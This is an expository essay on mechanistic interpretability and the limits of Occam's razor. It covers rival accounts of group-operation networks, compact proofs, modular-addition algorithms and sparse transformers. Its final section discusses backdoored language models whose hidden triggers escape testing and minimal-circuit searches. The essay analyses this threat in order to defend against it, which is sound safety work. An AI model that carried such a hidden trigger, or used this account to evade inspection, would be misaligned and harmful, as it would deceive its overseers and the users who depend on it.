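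Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six cards. In over 99 per cent of the hidden units, a permutation's coset helped to predict its contribution to the unit, and in most units the coset determined the contribution almost exactly. Deleting the units that did not fit this pattern left the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks unchanged. The researchers also tested predictions of their account by altering the networks. For example, reversing the sign of the contributions from x alone reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing the signs for both x and y did not reduce it.

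Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted an account based on cosets equally well. In S₃, for example, the trace is always one less than the number of cards that z and xy send to the same place, so a network that counts matching cards produces the scores expected from matrix multiplication. Apart from a one-dimensional representation that records only whether a permutation is even or odd, they found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices.

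The accounts conflict because they describe different steps in the same hidden layer. The disagreement also shows that examining a network's internals doesn't always settle the matter as quickly as it did for the two XOR networks. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) still cites the case as a reminder that experts disagree about what a model has learned.

### An account that covers both findings

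Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices shuffle a small set of points, which they call a ρ-set. For S₃, the ρ-set can be the three corners of the triangle. For the most common large representation of S₅, it is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

The table above already contains the idea. If one draws a line parallel to the side of the triangle between places 1 and 3, the corners' positions along it are −2, 0 and 2 in suitable units. Wu and colleagues found that the hidden units work with such positions. In the simplest case there is one unit for each ordered pair of points, b and b′, which makes nine for S₃. Each unit has these weights:

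- l(x) is the position of the point that x takes to b.
- r(y) is minus the position of the point to which y takes b′.
- u(z) is −b·ρ(z)b′, which is lowest for answers that take b′ to b.

For S₃, with corners at distance 1 from the centre, u(z) is −1 if the answer z takes b′ to b and ½ otherwise. Across all nine units, the right answer scores a total of 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1, for any x and y.

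Both earlier findings follow from this. The weights are combinations of the entries of a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They also take one value for each point, and therefore one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a weight function has both properties exactly when it has the form they describe. They mainly added a description of how the units fit together. All the units for a set of points measure along the same line, and every pair of points has a unit. The formula has no separate step that multiplies two matrices.

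They also showed that the earlier interventions had been weak evidence, by repeating them on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account cannot apply. Yet these networks responded to every intervention in the same direction as the earlier ones. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had made the S₅ networks more confident in the right answers, which had seemed especially telling. But ReLU(t) is half of t plus half of |t|, and in the new account the halves of t cancel when the units are added up, so the replacement just doubles the scores.

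Later theory supports part of Wu and colleagues' account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each hidden unit towards a single irreducible representation, with weights of the same form as in Wu and colleagues' account, though their networks square each unit's input instead of applying ReLU. Cosets also require that the representation's matrices permute a small set of points.

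### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but takes a long time. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. This minimum may be lower than the true accuracy, because they must assume the worst about anything their explanation leaves out.

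Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, then copy what they attend to. The table compares four of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Use the division into separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
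| Use a detailed account of what the paths do | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts hardly vary | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network guarantees twice the accuracy.

For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
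2. Find the smallest margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. In the S₃ example this is 4 − 1 = 3.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of these right.

If the idealised network is unlike the real one, the difference in step 3 is large and the proof guarantees little, but what it does guarantee is still true. The method can therefore distinguish between explanations with identical outputs. For example, XOR networks A and B agree on all four Boolean inputs, but if B were used as the idealised version of A, the same kind of calculation would give a guarantee only for the input (0, 0).

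Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 per cent, but was near 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. Checking a network took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. These times exclude finding the explanation, which included repeating a fragile step and keeping the best result. The time saved grows with the size of the group, because the number of steps in the proof increases with the square of that size and the number in the exhaustive check increases with the cube.

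The proof based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues describe no separate proof for the matrix account, which does not explain how ReLU units multiply matrices. But a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, and Wu and colleagues concede that some worst-case assumptions in the coset proof may have been too strong.

The researchers' own account fitted 55 of the 100 networks, with an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. When they inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found many in which the units did not all measure along the same line, or some pairs of points had no unit. All 100 networks had both the matrix and the coset patterns, so the earlier findings alone would not have shown that anything was missing. The account fitted 52 per cent of the networks trained on S₄, but only 22 per cent of those trained on A₅, the group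 of even permutations of five cards.

### The part that simplicity played

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compact proofs measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Both are needed because running the network on every input gives the best possible guarantee of its accuracy without explaining anything, while the shortest proof guarantees only that its accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much.

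Accuracy settled the permutation dispute. The work required by the coset proof grows at the same rate as the work required by the successful proof, so speed was no reason to prefer either, but only the successful proof guaranteed anything. The successful account is also more detailed, since it includes the earlier observations about individual units and adds several facts about how the units fit together. The matrix and coset accounts were both incomplete, so anyone who used Occam's razor to choose between them in 2023 would have picked an incomplete account.

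The case also shows that the right measure of simplicity can be hard to guess. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices. But S₅ has two representations with 4×4 matrices, and networks learned one of them far more often than the other. They also sometimes learned representations with larger matrices. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest ρ-set has five points for the common 4×4 representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete set of hidden units needs 25 units for the common representation and 100 for the rare one. Across all the representations, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn the representation. Choosing this measure required first discovering what the hidden units do.

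### Larger networks

Compact proofs do not yet work for large models. The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is that small errors add up. An idealised network differs slightly from the real one in many places. These differences may largely cancel in practice, but unless the explanation shows why, the proof has to assume the worst case, in which none of them cancel. In the transformers the team studied, simplifying several matrices separately raised the possible error by orders of magnitude and made the guarantee worthless.

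People have also had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to generate a proof from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers at once. In a language model with 33 million weights, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that affect the same neuron.

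In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculate how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can stray from a language model's activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. Extra training reduced this limit by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. But their software treats each layer separately and can't yet follow errors through the whole model.

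Explanations of large models are also often incomplete. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers may find one pathway behind a behaviour without knowing whether others contribute, and that most methods for finding circuits explain only one token at a time. A proof would have to cover the worst case for every missing pathway.

### Do the accounts have to compete?

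Perhaps researchers should not expect to settle on a single account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that every network has one true division into parts. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step in a larger mechanism, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on the question. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

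Sparse autoencoders divide the same activations more or less finely depending on the experimenter's choices. This is a problem only if one of the divisions has to be the true one. Méloux and colleagues discuss the similar, pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

This reply works when the accounts can all be true. That includes much of the permutation dispute, since the same weights can be both combinations of matrix entries and constant on cosets. It would also include an account that described the whole network as multiplying permutations and made no claim about the hidden layer.

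Two accounts cannot both be right when one includes a step that the other rules out. The hidden layer either multiplies matrices on the way to the answer or does not, and both original accounts described that layer at the same level of detail. We also cannot treat them as one theory, as some philosophers treat Lorentz's and Einstein's, because they imply different things about the weights, which anyone can inspect. Stander and colleagues found that the output weights of units for the same coset had an average correlation of 81 per cent. The correlation was about zero for units for different but closely related subgroups, even though these units often shared a representation.

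This kind of conflict remains even when researchers have different purposes. Anyone who wanted to edit the output weights would need to know which units belong together, while someone who only wanted the product of two permutations wouldn't need a mechanistic account at all.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers can sometimes find out whether two networks work in the same way before they know what that way is. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a method for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They regard two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they:

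1. make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the behaviour;
2. measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's hidden activations into another's;
3. count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

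Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm, which suggests that the method can also detect partial similarity.

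They then compared language models on predicting which of two people receives something. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes use one circuit for this, and that GPT-2 small and medium use a different one. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. If a large model and a small one share an interpretation, researchers can study the small one instead. Sun and Toneva suggest studying the Pythia model with 160 million weights in place of the one with 2.8 billion.

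The method could also help researchers choose between rival accounts of one network. They could build a network to match each account, as Sun and Toneva did for their six algorithms, and see which one the trained network resembles. They would not have to decide which account is simpler. But the method compares activations only through linear transformations, so it has the same limitation as linear alignment maps.

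## Does training make the simplest account likely to be true?

Training gives us some reason to expect that a network computes a simple function, but much less reason to expect that it does so in the simplest way. The evidence suggests that training often produces redundant or piecemeal mechanisms unless someone designs the training to prevent them, so we can't assume that the simplest account is true without checking it. This matters most for large networks, where nobody can yet check every account as thoroughly as researchers checked the accounts of the permutation networks.

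### Training favours simple functions

A network with far more weights than training examples can fit the examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would give poor results on new inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated why such networks usually do well anyway. They used functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits can represent each function. They measured a function's complexity, K, by estimating how far a standard compression method could shorten its string.

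They first set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f was at most about

P(f) ≈ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than chance on the test. The trained networks did much better than chance when the function they had to learn was simple.

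Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The networks still fitted the training examples but made many more mistakes on new inputs when the target function was simple. When it was very complex, the networks did badly with either range. A bias towards simple functions therefore helps only because the functions people want networks to learn tend to be simple.

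*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises other evidence that common ways of building and training networks strongly favour simple functions. But the strength of this bias depends on the training method. In linear networks, ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, learns the strongest patterns in the data first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) discusses a variant called spectral gradient descent, which learns all the patterns at the same speed and so lacks this form of simplicity bias.

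*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained on little data rely on simple shortcuts. With more data, they switch to complex features once the improvement in predictions outweighs the added description length. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work that constructed noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn because their bias toward simple functions is too strong. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cautions that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, so two studies of "simplicity bias" may be about different things.

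### Compression and generalisation

A second argument starts from the fact that large networks do well on new data. Suppose one can write a model down in L bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and that it was trained on n independent examples. If we measure error on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

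With a million examples and δ set at 1 per cent, the last term is about 0.02 for a model of 1,000 bits and 0.19 for one of 100,000 bits. There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit a million examples by luck.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to explain why large networks generalise. The bounds guarantee that a model with a short description will do well on new data, but a model without a known short description may also do well.

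Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions of language models than earlier methods could provide. Each description specifies how to repeat the training of a "student" model, rather than listing its weights. The student generates possible training texts, a "teacher" model selects among them, and the code records only the selections, which take few bits when the two models already make similar predictions. Among models with the same error, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, across a roughly 100-fold range in the number of weights.

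Someone could use this code to rebuild the student exactly without knowing how it answers a question. The code is a short description of where the weights came from, but a mechanistic account explains what the network does with them. Evidence that a network is compressible is therefore not evidence that it has a short mechanistic account.

### Simple functions, complicated mechanisms

The evidence from Boolean functions has a similar limit. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a list of outputs, and behaviourally equivalent accounts give the same list, so a bias towards simple functions cannot favour one of these accounts over another.

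Training may even make redundant mechanisms more likely. Suppose a network sends its input x along three parallel paths, multiplies it by a separate weight on each, and adds the results. Its output is (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)x. If each weight is −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible networks. The table leaves out the functions −x, −2x and −3x, which mirror the last three rows.

| Function | Networks that compute it | Those that use as few paths as possible |
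|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| x | 6 | 3 |
| 2x | 3 | 3 |
| 3x | 1 | 1 |

If we choose the weights at random, the simplest function is the most likely, because there are so many unnecessarily complicated ways to compute it. In six of the seven networks that compute it, two paths carry signals that cancel each other.

Training does not choose weights at random, and it often includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If the target in this example were 0, weight decay would favour setting all three weights to zero. But if the target is x and the weights can be any numbers, a single path with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, whereas three paths with weights of ⅓ have a penalty of ⅓. Weight decay therefore favours using all three paths, and someone who assumed that the network used only one would be wrong.

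### The clock and the pizza

Real networks can learn the same function in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers had already found that such networks place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Zhong and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm and found a second one, which they called Pizza.

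In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, at the other end of the same line.

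The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The two algorithms also give different scores to a possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers when they are in their usual order, the scores are:

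Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer always scores 1 in the Clock algorithm. In the Pizza algorithm on a 12-hour clock, it scores 0.87 for 1 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7.

Zhong and colleagues studied what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying its width and its attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention ranged from constant to learned in the usual way. Among the networks that arranged numbers in circles and were perfectly accurate on held-out examples, those with little learned attention mostly used Pizza and those with more mostly used Clock. In wider networks, Clock became the more common algorithm only at higher levels of learned attention.

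The researchers explain that the Clock algorithm has to multiply numbers, which learned attention makes possible, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. How simple an algorithm is for a network therefore depends on the operations its architecture provides. When the researchers isolated a single circle in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. They also found signs of hybrids, and only about a third of the perfectly accurate one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles.

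### One method after all?

Later studies argue that these mechanisms are more alike than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares them to a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then combining the results.

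This does not work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each neuron responds when the answer is in a set of numbers close together on one of the circles. The network then outputs the number that best fits all these sets. The sets are approximate cosets, so this extends the coset account of the permutation networks. They found the pattern in networks of different designs and depths, and the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

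On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm, much as two programs can perform the same search but store their data differently. One simple account then fits both networks, but it doesn't specify how each computes its features.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the detailed mechanisms are the same too. They examined the inputs to groups of neurons just after attention in the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza model, these inputs formed the disc expected from Pizza, with more than 99 per cent of their variation in two dimensions. Neurons in the Clock model also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of Pizza. In hundreds of newly trained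 networks, the two architectures were almost indistinguishable by these measures. They conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

If that is right, the simpler idea that all these networks share a method was better than the idea that they use unrelated ones, but simplicity was a poor guide to how a single network adds. The Clock algorithm, the more familiar and arguably the more straightforward account, was wrong even for the network that had seemed to be the best example of it. The results so far concern modular addition, so they don't show that networks trained on other tasks will also share a method.

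### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic in a less unified way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". They first found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96 per cent of its performance on questions it answered correctly. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough for good performance on each of the four operations.

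Many of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output any number in that range. Others respond when a number is even, for example, or falls in a certain range. Each rule makes the right answer slightly more likely, and the model usually gives that answer because more of the rules favour it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following at least one such rule.

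They tested this account by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule reduced accuracy on questions to which that rule applied from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent. Accuracy on other questions fell less. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same question reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

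Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training and found that it relied on such rules from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic well. They found no sign of an earlier algorithm that the rules had replaced.

Addition takes only a few lines to define, but these models approximate it with a long list of rules. This resembles the two paths that researchers found in Claude, and the simplest account that fits the correct answers would again be the method taught in schools.

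A simpler description might still unify the rules, as happened with modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories themselves, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the questions that activated it overlapped enough with the questions the rule predicted would activate it. They acknowledge that people may impose their own concepts on a model in this way. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token, and models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

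### Simplified models and new inputs

A simplified account can match a network on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as ([]{}). The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then replaced part of each network with a simpler version and compared the modified network's predictions with the original's.

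One simplified version of the network kept only the directions in which the vectors that control attention vary most. With just four dimensions, it made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

Another simplification made the network attend only to the most relevant position instead of several. This version matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. Its higher accuracy made it a worse account of the network, because it did not reproduce the network's mistakes.

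Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger for tasks that required a precise procedure, such as matching brackets, than for tasks where many local clues pointed to the same answer.

These results also limit the argument from overfitting. Extra detail in a model of data may reflect only accidental errors in the data, but extra detail in a network may be part of how it works, so an account that leaves it out can predict the wrong outputs.

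### Training networks to have simple mechanisms

Researchers can also change the training so that simple accounts are more likely to be true. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually increased the proportion of zeros until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

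The models learned to write Python code. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one to a set standard, fixing every other component at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model of similar overall ability.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels that carry information, and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

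1. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

This circuit can do the task almost perfectly without the rest of the network, and the network does badly if one removes the circuit.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, although the simplest guess would be that it counts the open brackets. If each open bracket contributes 1, two of them give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.05 in a text of 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists correctly if they were long enough, and it did. Dense models of similar ability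 made the same mistake. The mechanistic account correctly predicted behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, the same kind of test that the simplified bracket models had failed, because it included the averaging, which a simpler account would have left out.

Making a model of a given size sparser, with more of its weights at zero, makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

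The results also depend partly on which circuits the researchers studied. They chose three to study closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also removed some redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand and adjusted others to compensate, so even this training method had not eliminated redundancy. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

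Later evidence about individual weights is encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether people can explain single weights in sparse and dense models. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the dense ones.

An account of a sparse model need not be true of a dense model that behaves the same way, for the same reason that an account of one XOR network need not be true of the other. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model, and back. They train the sparse model and bridges so that a computation can switch from one model to the other partway through with little effect on the output. This is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs alone, but the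 results are preliminary.

### Should interpretability be part of training?

Srinivas (2026) argues in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that all networks should be designed for interpretation. Training rewards a network only for its outputs, but researchers interpret its features and gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly). Srinivas considers these internal properties arbitrary because very different ones can produce the same behaviour.

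The problem with gradients is that two functions can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have different gradients there. For example, x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their gradients at those points are 1 and about 7.3. Srinivas recommends training models to be smooth, which would rule out the second function's rapid wiggles, and suggests that similar constraints could make features less arbitrary. He says it is an open question which constraints would work best.

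A reader of the essay objected that the real problem is models that agree on nearly all the inputs people care about and differ only on inputs that rarely occur. This is a useful correction, because the wiggles matter only if someone will use inputs between the whole numbers.

Srinivas is right that outputs do not determine internal structure, but "arbitrary" is too strong for what training produces. The networks in the modular addition studies developed very similar internal structures, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Srinivas considers it risky to rely on such regularities, which is reasonable when nobody has checked that they hold in a new model. But researchers can still find out which mechanism training produced, even if it could have produced a different one.

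Researchers who design a network for interpretation have a better reason than Occam's razor to expect a simple mechanism, because they know what the training rewarded. But they have to choose the right kind of simplicity. In the example of the three paths, penalising squared weights spreads the computation over all three paths, while limiting the number of non-zero weights forces the network to use only one. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values favours neither arrangement, since the sum is 1 either way.

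### When the simple account leaves out a trigger

Even if the simplest account is usually right, relying on it may be a mistake when the exceptions are dangerous. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe models that behave normally on ordinary prompts but differently when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger, such a model can match a model without one on every test. The simpler account is then that the model has no trigger, and accepting it would mean missing behaviour that could be dangerous.

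The two models behave the same only on the prompts that people have tried, so using the razor to choose between them is the wider use that Gibbs warns against. More testing would help, but only slowly if the trigger is rare. Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. A test of 10,000 ordinary prompts then has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. If one model in 1,000 has such a trigger, passing the test raises the odds that a model has none from 999:1 to about 1,009:1.

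A prior based on description length could make someone far too confident. If mentioning the trigger makes an account 20 bits longer, a prior proportional to 2^(−L) puts the odds against that account at about a million to one. The odds are the same whether the model comes from a trusted developer or from someone with a reason to tamper with it.

Looking inside the model helps only if the search does not discard the evidence. Methods for finding the smallest circuit remove whatever is not needed for the test prompts, which is likely to include the parts that respond to the trigger. The resulting circuit may correctly describe how the model handles those prompts, but it does not establish that the model does nothing else.

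Whether a model is worth inspecting depends on how much damage a hidden trigger could do, as well as how likely one is. Suppose an undetected trigger would cause €100 million of damage, and a thorough inspection that would find it costs €10,000. If one model in 1,000 has a trigger, skipping the inspection saves €10,000 but creates an expected loss of €100,000. The inspection is worth paying for, even though the simpler account is true of 999 models in 1,000.
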